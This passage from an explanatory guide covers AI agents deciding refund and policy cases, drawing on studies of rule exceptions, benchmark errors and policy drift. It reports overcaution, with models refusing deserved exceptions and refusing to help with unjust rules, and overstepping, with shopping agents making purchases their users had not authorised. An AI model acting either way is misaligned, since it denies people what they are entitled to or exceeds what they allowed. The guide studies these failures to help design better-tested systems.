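DiSorbo and colleagues first told four models to decide by outcomes, by duties or by good character, the three main approaches in moral philosophy. This made little difference, because a model can generate a justification for refusing under any of them. For example, when told to weigh outcomes, GPT-4o cited the possibility that the friend would be upset about the extra cent.

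Making GPT-4o-mini reason step by step about the policy and the exception before answering helped slightly. The average gap between its answers and people's fell from 45.3 to 40.6 points. The number of combinations with a significant difference also fell, from 60 to 51, but these runs had far fewer requests per question, which alone makes significant differences harder to detect.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, worked much better. Some models learned from people's yes-or-no answers alone, and others from the answers and the reasons for them. The figures below are the average gaps between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

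| Model | Before training | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers with reasons | Trained with reasons, tested on other situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

The paper's claim in its abstract that the reasons were critical holds for GPT-4o but not for Gemini, which did slightly better without them. Even for GPT-4o the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets as possible breaches of its usage rules. The figure without reasons covers four situations with 303 examples each, and the figure with reasons covers five situations with 50 each.

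The last column matters most to an operator, who wants the model to handle cases that nobody listed. A model trained on one situation also made decisions closer to people's in the other nine. DiSorbo and colleagues scrambled the severity levels and repeated the comparison to test whether the models had only learned to say yes more often. The models matched people better on the true order than on the scrambled ones, so they had learned to take some account of severity.

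Matching people's refusal rates may not be the right target. If 72.7% of people accept the torn shirt, a model gets a perfect score by accepting about 73 of every 100 torn shirts and refusing the other 27 on identical facts. A model that accepted all of them would agree with the majority but miss the target by 27 points. *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* (Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney, 2024) describes a lender who decides by picking 0 or 1 at random. An applicant with unusual circumstances might get the loan, but only by luck, because the circumstances played no part in the decision. With the randomness turned off, however, the fine-tuned models answered each question almost the same way every time, which is what a refund desk needs.

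None of the prompts in the experiment allowed the model to depart from the policy, although allowing this is the easiest remedy and the one a manager would try first. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025), a follow-up, comes closer to this with a prompt that has the model work out what the user wants, classify the rule, weigh the outcomes and justify the choice.

### Whose judgement should count

An organisation should not use a survey's majority answer as its reference decision. The participants earned $2.73 for about 11 minutes' work on ten situations, and none of them paid for the refunds or answered to an auditor. A real caseworker may not be legally allowed to approve someone whose income is a dollar over the limit. In the food-stamp situation, a refusal means a wait of up to 45 days, which is much less harmful than getting no benefits at all. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals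 might follow the policy more closely, and that people in other countries might decide differently.

The survey is still a useful guide to what customers will think. Roughly three in four people think it is wrong for a shop to refuse to take back a shirt that arrived torn, and a shop that refuses such returns should at least know that it is doing so.

### Newer models, and the opposite error

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from late 2026. Related studies suggest that the rigidity persists in some newer models but depends heavily on the task.

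Models can often recognise what a rule is for. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes earlier work in which models and people gave very similar judgements about whether someone had broken a rule. It uses the example of a ban on shoes in a flat, meant to keep the floor clean, to distinguish breaking a rule's wording from defeating its purpose. But models don't always act on that understanding. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time, though in 57.5% of cases they engaged with why the rule might not hold. Helping someone evade a rule is different from deciding a case under it, but a refund agent could similarly recognise why a rule might not hold and still enforce it.

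*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on cases in which following the written policy gives the wrong result. In one, a customer receives a broken chair and asks to exchange it for an identical one. The retail policy allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product, so an agent that follows it literally has to refuse. On airline cases of this kind, Gemini succeeded 1% of the time and Claude 30%, compared with 66% and 62% on the benchmark's original tasks. On retail cases, they succeeded 31% and 47% of the time, compared with 82% and 87% on the original tasks. Choi and colleagues built these cases from tasks that four leading models had consistently failed, so some of the drop was inevitable.

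The wording of a rule affects whether some models follow it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compared rules phrased with "must", "should" and weaker verbs. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 complied almost every time, whatever the verb. Grok and DeepSeek mostly stopped complying once the wording was weaker than a command. If a policy says the agent "should" refuse late requests, one model could therefore treat this as a firm rule and another as a suggestion.

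Agents also make the opposite error of failing to follow a rule. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long sets of standing instructions, found that they frequently carry out the check a rule requires and then act against its result. In other failures, they followed the customer's immediate request instead of the standing rule. The agents had found the handbook and quoted the relevant sections.

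These results are more compatible than they seem. In the exceptions experiment, the rule appears a sentence or two before the question, and the model has nothing else to attend to. *HANDBOOK.md* attributes the failures it reports to the rules' influence fading over many turns and tool calls. The same model could therefore refuse the kettle in a short exchange and pay for clearance goods at the end of a long one. An operator should test for both errors, because an agent that is too strict on one kind of case may be too lax on another.

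### The case for strictness

A strict agent treats equal cases equally, and customers can predict what it will do. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes case that other researchers had already tried on judges and law students. They varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant appeared. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathy, much as the students had, while the judges did the opposite. Telling the model to take sympathy into account did not change this, nor did asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule (Posner and Saran, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

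In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner was not wholly reassured. He asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", because law students are rigid in the same way as the models.

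Strict adherence to policy might be right for a refund desk. A shop's managers can change a bad rule the same day, so the desk has less need than a judge to develop the rules while applying them. DiSorbo and colleagues also accept that strict adherence may be better where an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many other people.

Strictness also protects the shop against customers who learn which story gets a refund. Suppose the shop refuses 2,000 requests a month for lateness, and 150 of its 300 exception cases deserve a refund that the wording denies. The shop then gives the model discretion, and customers hear that the neighbour story works. If one late customer in ten tells it falsely and the model believes them all, the shop makes 200 wrong grants to avoid 150 wrong refusals. These numbers are invented, but a manager has to make the same comparison. Discretion leads to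 far fewer wrong grants once the agent can check the courier's record.

Kidder and colleagues, by contrast, defend what other scholars have called a right to be an exception. On their view, it is wrong to refuse to consider someone's claim that their case is different, even though the person may be making excuses and a decision-maker who listens may well conclude that they are. That seems right for decisions about someone's liberty or livelihood. The duty is presumably lighter in the kettle case, though the shop could still read the message.

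Microsoft AI has drafted a *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its future models. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The 37-page document is about keeping humans in control, as Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview carried by Deccan Chronicle in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

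Such a rule would presumably stop an airline agent from upgrading a ticket just to make it cancellable. It is less helpful in the kettle case, because refusing the refund counts as completing the task in the software, and a person with authority who grants an exception is not working around anything. For a refund agent, the best way to "fail" would be to hand the case to such a person.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

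Strictness and discretion both assume that somebody knows the right decision, which is sometimes doubtful in τ²-bench. One airline task depends on a clause that gives customers with travel insurance a full refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons. In the benchmark's reference answer, the agent cancels insured flights for a customer who has some other reason. Choi and colleagues treat that answer as the airline's real requirement and the clause as badly written, so they think an agent should learn to cancel. Cao treats the clause as the policy, finds no reading of it that supports the reference answer, and concludes that the benchmark is wrong. An agent that refused to cancel would therefore fail by Choi and colleagues' standard but pass by Cao's.

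Cao read the airline and retail policies clause by clause before looking at any agent's behaviour, and found 17 places where a competent agent could defend more than one action. Fifteen were in the airline policy, and they affected seven of its 50 tasks. GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 then attempted every task four times. They succeeded in 37% of runs on the seven affected tasks and 51% on the others. GPT-5 had the largest gap, with 32.1% on the affected tasks and 64.5% on the others, while the other two models each had a gap of about five points. The size of the effect is uncertain because only seven tasks were affected and Cao's own judgement determined which readings were defensible.

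The contradictions between reference answers are harder to dismiss. An airline customer who cannot change a basic economy flight might cancel it and book a new one, and the policy does not cover this. The reference answer in one task is to refuse the change and pass the customer to a person, while in another the agent is supposed to change the flights. The benchmark's next version, τ³-bench, revised all seven tasks but left the policy text alone. As a result, a customer may upgrade a ticket to change it in one task but not in another, under the same clause. Cao also lists as unresolved whether a "business flight" includes one upgraded after booking, and the disagreement over *Soteria*'s cancelled reservation depends on that question.

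The retail policy had two gaps, but neither affected a result because the retail tools blocked the disputed actions. A tool that enforces one interpretation of a policy makes the agent consistent, though that interpretation may still be wrong.

Some benchmarks contain wrong reference answers or scoring errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks of policy decisions. In one tax benchmark, 27 of the 300 reference answers were wrong because they did not apply an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gives a negative result. Correcting them raised the scores of all three models tested. Another benchmark's scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as about $26 million. After Xiao and Cai fixed that and a fault in how the program handled zero, the same model replies scored between 87 and 91 out of 96, up from 8 or 9.

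They also found 279 groups of cases in one benchmark with identical inputs and conflicting labels. If three identical cases carry the labels "violation", "violation" and "no violation", a system that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least one wrong. In one test set of 11,545 cases, such conflicts guarantee at least 61 misses.

A shop can run the same test on its own records by grouping past requests that share the relevant facts and looking for groups in which clerks decided differently. Those cases still need a reference decision, as the download code does.

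### Write it in, leave it to the model, or refer it

Writing the exception into the policy is the easiest fix when the case is foreseeable and the facts are on record. For the kettle, one sentence would be enough: "Count the 30 days from the date the customer received the parcel if the courier's record shows that this was later than the delivery date." Choi and colleagues tested such clarifications. When people who knew the intended policy wrote one for each gap, Gemini's success rate on the airline cases rose from 1% to 90%.

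Finding the faulty clause is the harder part. Choi and colleagues built a system that revises an agent's notes on the policy after testers comment on the agent's decisions. Gemini reached 31% with only a pass or fail for each case, and 74% with a sentence on what the agent should have done. Reviewers at a refund desk should therefore explain what was wrong with a decision as well as marking it wrong. New wording can also make a rule too broad. After one correction about travel insurance, the agent began to allow voluntary cancellations it should have refused, and a later correction had to narrow the rule.

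Trivial breaches need a different decision. A two-day grace period turns the 30-day limit into a 32-day limit, and somebody will then ask for an exception on day 33. The shop should either keep the 30-day limit or extend it, and enforce its choice in code, because a request on day 31 doesn't require a model's judgement.

Leaving the decision to the model makes sense when the amount is small, the shop can reverse a mistake, and experienced staff agree on similar cases. A returned jumper with a missing label might qualify. The shop can cap the value of such refunds and require the model to record which fact it based each decision on, so a reviewer can check it.

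Everything else should go to a person, particularly cases where rules conflict, where the policy doesn't cover the situation, or where the decision depends on an unverified story. Even reviewing all 300 monthly exception cases, at ten minutes each, would take the shop 50 hours a month, which is manageable at this scale. Cao points out that human employees rely on supervisors and knowledge of the organisation to deal with gaps in a policy, and an agent has neither unless someone provides them.

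However, the agent has to notice that a case is exceptional. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studied shopping agents that could buy something at once or ask the user to confirm. Without a written policy, the 16 models exceeded what people had authorised at rates between 39% and 87%, and they asked for confirmation in only 4% of cases. With each person's policy in writing, they asked in 32% of cases, while people wanted to confirm 50%. Unauthorised purchases fell by 35 percentage points on average, but the share of permitted purchases that the agents failed to make rose from 15% to 36%. The policies came from the test cases, so performance on unfamiliar purchases could be worse.

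A refund desk should therefore not rely on the model to flag the cases it is unsure about. Ordinary code can refer a case to a person when the model proposes a refusal for lateness and the courier's record shows a second handover. Before the model decides, the shop can also ask it separately whether the customer gives a reason that the rule's author may not have considered, and send the case to a person if so. Models seem to recognise such reasons more often than they act on them, so this could catch many cases like the kettle, but it needs testing.

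Referring a case to a person is too slow in an emergency. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people whether a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar may skip the queue at a deli, and 88% said yes. An organisation that could face urgent cases, such as a benefits office, should decide in advance what the agent may do while it waits for a person, such as making a small provisional payment.

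### Building a set of exception cases

A test set drawn from past requests would contain few exception cases, so the shop has to write them. Cao's audit includes four questions to ask about each clause, and applying them to the 30-day rule shows what they can find.

- Does the clause cover this situation at all? A download code has no delivery date.
- What happens at the edge? A customer may write at 11 p.m. on day 30, in another time zone.
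- How does it combine with other clauses? A clearance kettle may arrive broken.
- What does it take for granted? The rule assumes that delivery puts the goods in the customer's hands.

The last question would have exposed the kettle case before launch.

The next step is to build a set of related cases from each discovery, because one case shows only whether the agent can handle that case. Choi and colleagues made three variants of every problem task: a simpler one, one with a different customer, and one with distractions. DiSorbo and colleagues varied the severity. Jin and colleagues varied who benefits, who suffers, and whether the act defeats the purpose of the rule. A set for the kettle could look like this.

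| Variant | Reference decision |
|---|---|
| The courier confirms that the neighbour had the parcel until 12 May, and the customer asks on 6 June | Grant |
| The courier has not replied yet | Refer |
| The courier's record shows the customer's own signature on 3 May | Refuse |
| The customer received the parcel on 12 May but asks on 20 June, 39 days later | Refuse |
| The kettle was a clearance item | Refuse |
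| Another customer's coat spent nine days at the wrong depot, and the courier confirms it | Grant |
| The original message also contains a complaint about a toaster and a question about vouchers | Grant |

About half of the test cases should require the agent to refuse or refer a request despite a sympathetic story. Otherwise, a model that grants every request would score well. The lamp case also needs its own family of test cases, because its wording suggests granting a request that should not be granted.

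Two experienced people should decide each case separately before they see the model's answer. If they disagree, the case belongs in the set with "refer" as its reference decision until the shop settles the policy. Some cases may have two acceptable answers. The shop should also run every case several times, because Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of the retail variants in a single attempt but succeeded four times in a row on only 22%. It should withhold a few families of cases from whoever writes the prompts and policy changes, to check whether an improvement carries over to cases they have not read.

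The reviewers will also need to know what each rule is for. Jin and colleagues asked people about a summer camp that banned jumping into the pool with a splash. When the ban was meant to protect artwork from water, only 32% of people would let a small child jump if she made a big splash but little noise. If the ban had been meant to prevent noise, her jump would have done no harm. The right decision about the kettle also depends on the rule's purpose. If the 30 days exist so that customers can change their minds, the buyer should get her refund. If they exist so that the shop can resell goods before the next model arrives, the nine days at the neighbour's delayed resale as much as any other nine days would have, and the refusal may be right. The shop should write the purpose beside the rule, where both the reviewers and the model can read it.

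## When the rules, the cases or the model change after launch

A test set shows how the refund desk performs with the policy, customers and model it had on the day of the test. Any of these can change the following week, and the results then no longer describe the current system.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose the desk has been running well since June. By the new year, four different things could have gone wrong.

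| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy | From 1 October, customers have 14 days to return electronics instead of 30 | The requests and the software |
| The cases that arrive | After Christmas, many requests come from people returning presents that someone else ordered | The right decision for each kind of request |
| The right decision for a given case | Word spreads that the neighbour story gets a refund, and most people who now tell it are lying | The policy's text and the look of the requests |
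| The model, the prompt or the tools | The supplier replaces the model with a newer one | The requests and the right decisions |

Statisticians describe such changes using X for a case and Y for the right decision. X includes everything the system can see about the case: the order record, the dates and the customer's message. P(X) is how often each kind of case arrives. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", is how often each decision is right among cases that look the same to the system. A change in either is called drift.

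The Christmas presents change P(X). Suppose the desk decides 98% of ordinary requests correctly but only half of the exception cases. With 300 exception cases among 10,000 requests a month, it makes 344 wrong decisions. If the presents raise the number of exception cases to 1,500 of the 10,000, it makes 920 wrong decisions, although its accuracy on each kind of case hasn't changed.

The neighbour story is an example of a change in P(Y|X), here the probability that a customer is honest given the request. Suppose 100 customers a month tell this story, the courier has no record to confirm or contradict it, and the desk pays them all. If the number of honest customers falls from 90 to 40, the number of wrong grants rises from 10 to 60 a month. The requests look the same throughout, so nobody could detect the change by studying them.

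A revised policy also changes P(Y|X), because headphones returned on day 20 used to qualify for a refund and now do not. It is worth treating separately because someone chose the wording and the start date, so the shop can prepare for the change, which it can't do when customers start lying without warning.

A new model may decide the same requests differently, even though it changes neither P(X) nor P(Y|X). A small edit to the prompt can have the same effect. For example, a line asking for a warmer tone can also make the model more generous. Suppliers sometimes degrade a model by accident, as Anthropic did in an episode described in the section on user feedback.

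The shop can detect some changes in P(X) from the incoming requests alone. To detect a change in P(Y|X), someone has to find out which decisions were right.

### A lender's agent and the superseded rule

A policy revision should be the easiest of these changes to handle, because the organisation makes it deliberately. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe one that went wrong in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*. They had deployed agents to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. Previously, staff and conventional software handled about 100 cases a day, and each case typically took two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases were finished the same day.

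One agent coordinated the others, which verified identity documents, fetched credit records and decided whether an applicant had to provide extra proof of identity. For that last decision, the system looked up the lender's policy in a document store.

The lender's compliance team then stopped requiring the extra proof from applicants above a certain credit score. An automatic feed delivered the new document to the store, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until someone did, the agents kept retrieving the old version and demanding proof from applicants who no longer had to give it.

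Internal audit found this. The agents and the lender's monitoring missed it, which is unsurprising because each decision cited a policy document that the lender had approved. The auditors treated it as a control failure even though the mistake caused too much checking. Guda and colleagues add that it might have breached US rules against unfair treatment of consumers.

The account omits how many applicants the mistake affected and how long it lasted, and outsiders cannot check it because the lender's records are confidential. It is also inconsistent about the cause. In one place, the failure results from a delay in signing off the new version, but in another, the lender introduced the sign-off afterwards as the remedy. If the second explanation is right, something else must have kept the old document in use. Either way, the agents applied a rule that the people responsible for it had already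 withdrawn.

### Choosing the version that applies

Guda and colleagues set out a procedure for retrieving a policy:

1. Find every policy document for this task and jurisdiction.
2. Keep the approved ones.
3. Of those, keep the ones whose start date has passed and whose end date has not. If none is left, send the case to a person.
4. Take the highest version number.
5. Compute a digest of the text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word, and compare it with the one on record. If they differ, send the case to a person.
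6. Record which version the case used.

As they acknowledge, this procedure would still have chosen the old rule. Step 2 discards the new version before anyone checks its start date, so the old version is chosen by default. If someone had entered an end date for the old version, step 3 would have found nothing and the case would have gone to a person. They therefore propose to apply the compliance team's dates first. If a newer version has arrived but nobody has approved it, the system should treat the old one as due to be replaced and send the affected cases to a person.

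This takes staff time, and the amount depends on which requests count as "affected". If the shop takes three days to approve its new limit for electronics, referring every request in that time would mean about 1,000 cases, or 167 hours at ten minutes each. If the software refers only requests that the old and new limits would decide differently, there might be 40 a day, or 20 hours of work over the three days. For a rule about dates, ordinary code can make that comparison.

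The procedure selects the policy in force today, but a customer who bought headphones on 28 September, when the shop promised a 30-day refund period, is probably entitled to those 30 days even if she asks for her refund in October. The shop should therefore select the version by the date of purchase. In the code below, `versions` holds all the refund policies for the customer's country.

```python
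def policy_for(order, versions):
    in_force = [v for v in versions
                if v.starts_on <= order.bought_on
                and (v.ends_on is None or order.bought_on <= v.ends_on)]
    if not in_force:
        return "refer", "no policy covers this purchase date"

    policy = max(in_force, key=lambda v: v.number)
    if not policy.signed_off:
        return "refer", f"version {policy.number} awaits sign-off"
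    if digest(policy.text) != policy.digest_on_record:
        return "refer", "text differs from the copy on record"
    return "use", policy
```

The code doesn't help if the new version never reaches the store. The shop can catch this by submitting a daily test request whose correct answer depends on the revision, such as a refund request for headphones bought in October and returned on day 20. If the system grants the refund, it is still using the old limit. A similar daily test, using a made-up applicant with a high credit score, would have exposed the lender's problem, probably within a day.

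### Rereading the policy before acting

An agent may also look up the right version of the policy and then keep using that version after the policy changes. This is most likely in long tasks, or when one agent reads the policy and passes its conclusions to others.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested policy changes on teams of two, four or eight model agents that shared information and proposed actions such as sending a record to someone. In every test case, the researchers reversed the policy partway through, either forbidding an allowed action or allowing a forbidden one. In one arm of the experiment, the agents acted on the saved policy. In the second, they reread the policy before proposing anything. In the third, they reread it, and software then checked that the proposal matched the current version. Each arm had 240 cases, and the current policy allowed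 the action in 120 of them.

| How the system handled the policy | Wrong actions carried out | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Used the saved copy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Reread it first | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Reread it first, then checked the version | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The first row follows almost automatically from the design, because a system that follows the old rule will get every case wrong if the rule has flipped in every case. The figures therefore don't measure how often this happens in live use. The other two rows are more informative. Rereading fixed nearly everything. Adding the version check prevented one more wrong action but also blocked 37 permitted ones, because many proposals lacked the correct records it required of their policy version and the sources of their information. A refund desk that refused those 37 customers would be worse off than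 with rereading alone. If it referred them to a person instead, the check might be worth having for large sums.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues told the agents why software had rejected their outdated proposals and gave them one chance to correct them. None of the 120 permitted actions went through, the same result as with no second chance. When the agents started from the current policy, all 120 went through. The refund desk should therefore restart a case when the policy changes rather than ask the model to correct its earlier decision.

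The policy in these experiments amounted to "allow" or "deny" for one specific action. A refund agent has to find the relevant sentence in a document and work out how it applies to the case. Rereading gives the model the current text, but the agents in *HANDBOOK.md* were also given their rules and often broke them.

### Old rules in the model's training and memory

Rereading does not help much if the old policy has been trained into the model. Some companies have an incentive to train it in. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* that the policies in real agents' instructions can run to about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and the operator pays for all of them on every request. They trained policies into two openly available models and replaced the document in the prompt with a short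 identifier, which shortened the input by up to 97.3%.

A model trained to memorize a policy can lose much of its ability to follow a different policy in its prompt. Before this training, one of the models tested, Qwen-3-32B, completed 53% of a difficult set of tasks with the policy in its prompt. After the most extensive training, it completed 47% from memory. When the prompt listed some changes to the policy it had learned, success fell to 25%, and when the prompt contained a completely new policy, success fell to 5%. A simpler training method produced no successes on partial changes. The model's score on a general test of following instructions barely moved, so an ordinary check of the trained model would not have revealed the problem.

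The tasks were artificial, mostly calculations on database fields under nested conditions, and each figure comes from a single run on a model from 2025. A newer model might be more flexible. But the result is a good reason to keep any rule that might change out of the training data. The same problem could affect the fine-tuning that brought models closer to people's judgement about exceptions. If a shop trains a model on hundreds of decisions made under a 30-day limit, the model may keep applying that limit after the shop changes it.

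An agent's memory can also preserve old rules. Some systems save an agent's successful runs and show them to it later as examples. Choi and colleagues tried two such systems on their cases in which the written policy gives the wrong result. On the retail cases, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 47% of the time without memory, 27% with one system and 30% with the other. Gemini 3 Pro gained a few points. Saved successes were right under the old understanding of the policy, so a shop that changes its limit for electronics should remove the examples that show refunds on day 20.

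Choi and colleagues' own system, PolicyBank, revises an agent's notes on the policy in response to testers' comments. It stores rules instead of examples, with one entry for each thing a tool can do, such as cancelling an insured booking. Each entry lists when it applies, what the agent must verify, who is eligible and what to do. On the same retail cases, Claude reached 78% with PolicyBank and Gemini reached 83%. Performance on the benchmark's original tasks did not drop.

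PolicyBank did less well on consistency. On the airline cases, Gemini with PolicyBank succeeded four times in a row on 48% of tasks, compared with 87% when people had written the clarification. If the shop already knows the new rule, it should write it down rather than leave an agent to infer it from corrections. Choi and colleagues tested badly worded policies, not revisions with a start date, and mention new regulations only as a possible extension. They also presented the related cases immediately after each correction, so the results do not show whether a correction still holds after hundreds of later ones.

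### Whether agents notice that something has changed

It would help if the agent could detect when its assumptions no longer held. Three benchmarks from 2026 test something like this, mostly on tasks very different from refunds.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. Their software, AGNI, starts from a successful run and identifies an assumption the run relied on, such as permission to save files in a certain folder. It then makes that assumption false, for example by making the folder read-only, while keeping the goal the same and the task possible. Seven models attempted the original and changed versions of each task five times.

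| Source of tasks | Pairs of tasks | Average success, original | Average success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

Even GPT-5.5, the strongest model on the original tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on the first set. The ranking also changed. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original version of those tasks (94.5% to 89.4%) but lower on the changed version (61.9% to 74.2%). A shop that chooses a model by its score on a fixed test could therefore pick the one that performs worse when the tasks change.

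These drops are larger than an average change would cause, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that defeated the original solution. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each detected a change in roughly 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Adding a description of the change to the instructions, without advice on how to respond, recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average.

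In *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), each task goes through a series of versions. In one series, the agent has to publish a web page, but the publishing method, the folder, the permissions and the rules on where to submit changes all change between versions. Other series use evolving software projects or a user's changing preferences. Average accuracy across all three areas was 39.6%. On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the individual versions but completed only 31.8% of the series, which mostly had five versions each. These figures are success rates on changing tasks, so they cannot be compared with AGNI's drops.

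Xu and colleagues trace some failures to memories that keep only the latest state. A new rule overwrites an old one that still applies to an earlier release or to another organisation. The refund desk would make this mistake with the customer who bought her headphones in September. To fix this, they logged every revision to the agent's memory, with the earlier content, the new content and the reason for the change. With this log, GPT-5.5 completed 45.5% of the series, although its success on individual versions rose by only 2.3 points.

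Of the three, *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a policy decision. Its 256 test scenarios come from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each, the agent sees the facts of a case and chooses among four actions, ordered from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines which is best. The agent can test invented cases to learn the rule, and it receives a score after each batch of real ones. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one of the old ones, and a third starts to count in the opposite direction.

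None of the eight models reached 70 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and Llama 3.1 8B, an old and small model, 8.1. In a separate assessment of how accurately they identified what had changed, Gemini scored 63.7 out of 100, GPT-6 Sol 47.6 and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 10.0. When the rule stayed the same, the main score was 6.2 points higher on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points and GPT-6 Sol hardly any. The weakest models gained less than one point, presumably because they had not learned the first rule either.

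These figures don't predict how a refund agent would respond to a new policy. In all three benchmarks, the agent gets a signal when its old approach stops working, either a failed command or a lower score. But when a refund agent applies last month's limit, the software reports success and the request closes. The next request usually starts with a fresh copy of the model that has no record of the last one. A refund agent is therefore much less likely to notice the change than the agents in AGNI, and a recognition rate of 80% is almost certainly too high to expect from it.

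A shop can tell its refund agent when the policy changes, so the agent doesn't need to discover the change by experiment. AGNI's result on disclosure and the experiment on rereading both suggest that telling the agent works far better than relying on it to notice. But the shop can't tell the agent about drift that the shop hasn't noticed itself, such as the spread of the neighbour story.

AGNI's tasks are most relevant to changes in tools. If a courier renames a field or moves its records and the old request fails, the agent faces much the same problem as when a folder becomes read-only. But if the courier's system answers the old request with valid but wrong data, the agent has no error to react to.

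### A procedure for making changes

The shop can avoid much of this trouble by treating every revision, such as the new limit for electronics, as a small relaunch.

A rule change starts with a numbered version of the policy that states its start date, the reason for the change and which purchases it covers. Someone then has to find every other copy of the old rule. The pre-execution check contains the number 30, the prompt may include a worked example about headphones, the agent's memory may contain old decisions, and the help page describes what customers can expect. From then on, the log should record the versions of the policy, model, prompt and tools used for each decision.

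Next comes the exception test set, whose reference decisions need updating before anyone runs it. The shop should add cases on both sides of the new line:

| Case | Reference decision |
|---|---|
| Headphones bought in October, returned on day 14 | Grant |
| The same headphones, returned on day 15 | Refuse |
| Headphones bought in September, returned on day 20 | Grant |
| A plain kettle bought in October, returned on day 20 | Grant |
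| A kettle with a digital display, returned on day 20 | Refer, until the shop decides whether it counts as electronics |

The plain kettle case matters as much as the headphones case, because a model may apply a new rule too widely. For the same reason, the shop should rerun all the old cases, several times each. Every few months, it should also ask its reviewers to decide a few old cases again, even if the policy hasn't changed. If their answers differ from the recorded ones, the right decision may have changed.

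The third step is to run the old and new versions side by side on live requests. The old version makes the real decisions. The new version receives the same requests, with tools that can look things up but not change anything, and the software records what the new version would have decided. For this trial, the shop has to treat current purchases as if the new limit already covered them, since otherwise it would apply to almost none of them.

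Suppose the two versions disagree on 160 of 2,000 requests. The shop wanted 90 of those disagreements, which concern electronics returned between day 15 and day 30, but the other 70 need an explanation. Some will be ordinary variation between runs, so the shop should also run the old version twice and count how often it disagrees with itself. If that happens on 20 requests, the revision has probably had side effects, and someone should read all 70 cases. Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence, because both may wrongly refuse the original kettle and the comparison would not reveal the error.

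A new model or an edited prompt should go through the same trial. In this case the policy has not changed, so the shop should expect the old and new versions to disagree only by chance or where the new version corrects a mistake. It helps to make one change at a time, because if the shop introduces the new limit and a new model on the same day, it will struggle to tell which caused the other 70 disagreements.

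Some requests will be open when the new version takes effect. They may be waiting in a person's queue, halfway through a conversation with the agent, or under appeal. The shop should list them, work out from the purchase date which version of the policy applies to each, and restart those that the agent began under the wrong one. It should also search the log for closed cases that fall under the new policy but were logged with the old version number. At the lender, that search would have found the applicants who had to supply proof that the new policy no longer required.

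## What aggregate metrics and automatic alarms miss

A shop that introduces every change carefully still needs to check whether last month's decisions were right. The refund desk can get most of its exception cases wrong even when its averages look excellent, and most managers would look at those averages first.

### How good accuracy hides bad decisions

Suppose 9,700 of the 10,000 monthly requests are ordinary, and the desk decides 1% of them wrongly. It also wrongly refuses 60% of the 300 exception cases, nearly all of which deserve a refund. Then a prompt edit makes the model stricter, and it wrongly refuses 90% of the exception cases.

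| | Requests | Wrong before the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 9,700 | 97 | 97 |
| Exception cases | 300 | 180 | 270 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 277 | 367 |
| Overall accuracy | | 97.2% | 96.3% |

Before the edit, exception cases make up 3% of requests but 65% of mistakes. The edit adds 90 wrong refusals a month but lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

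The shop might not notice even that, because it doesn't know the true accuracy. In a random sample of 400 requests, reviewers should find about 11 mistakes before the edit and 15 after it, and chance alone can easily shift the count by four.

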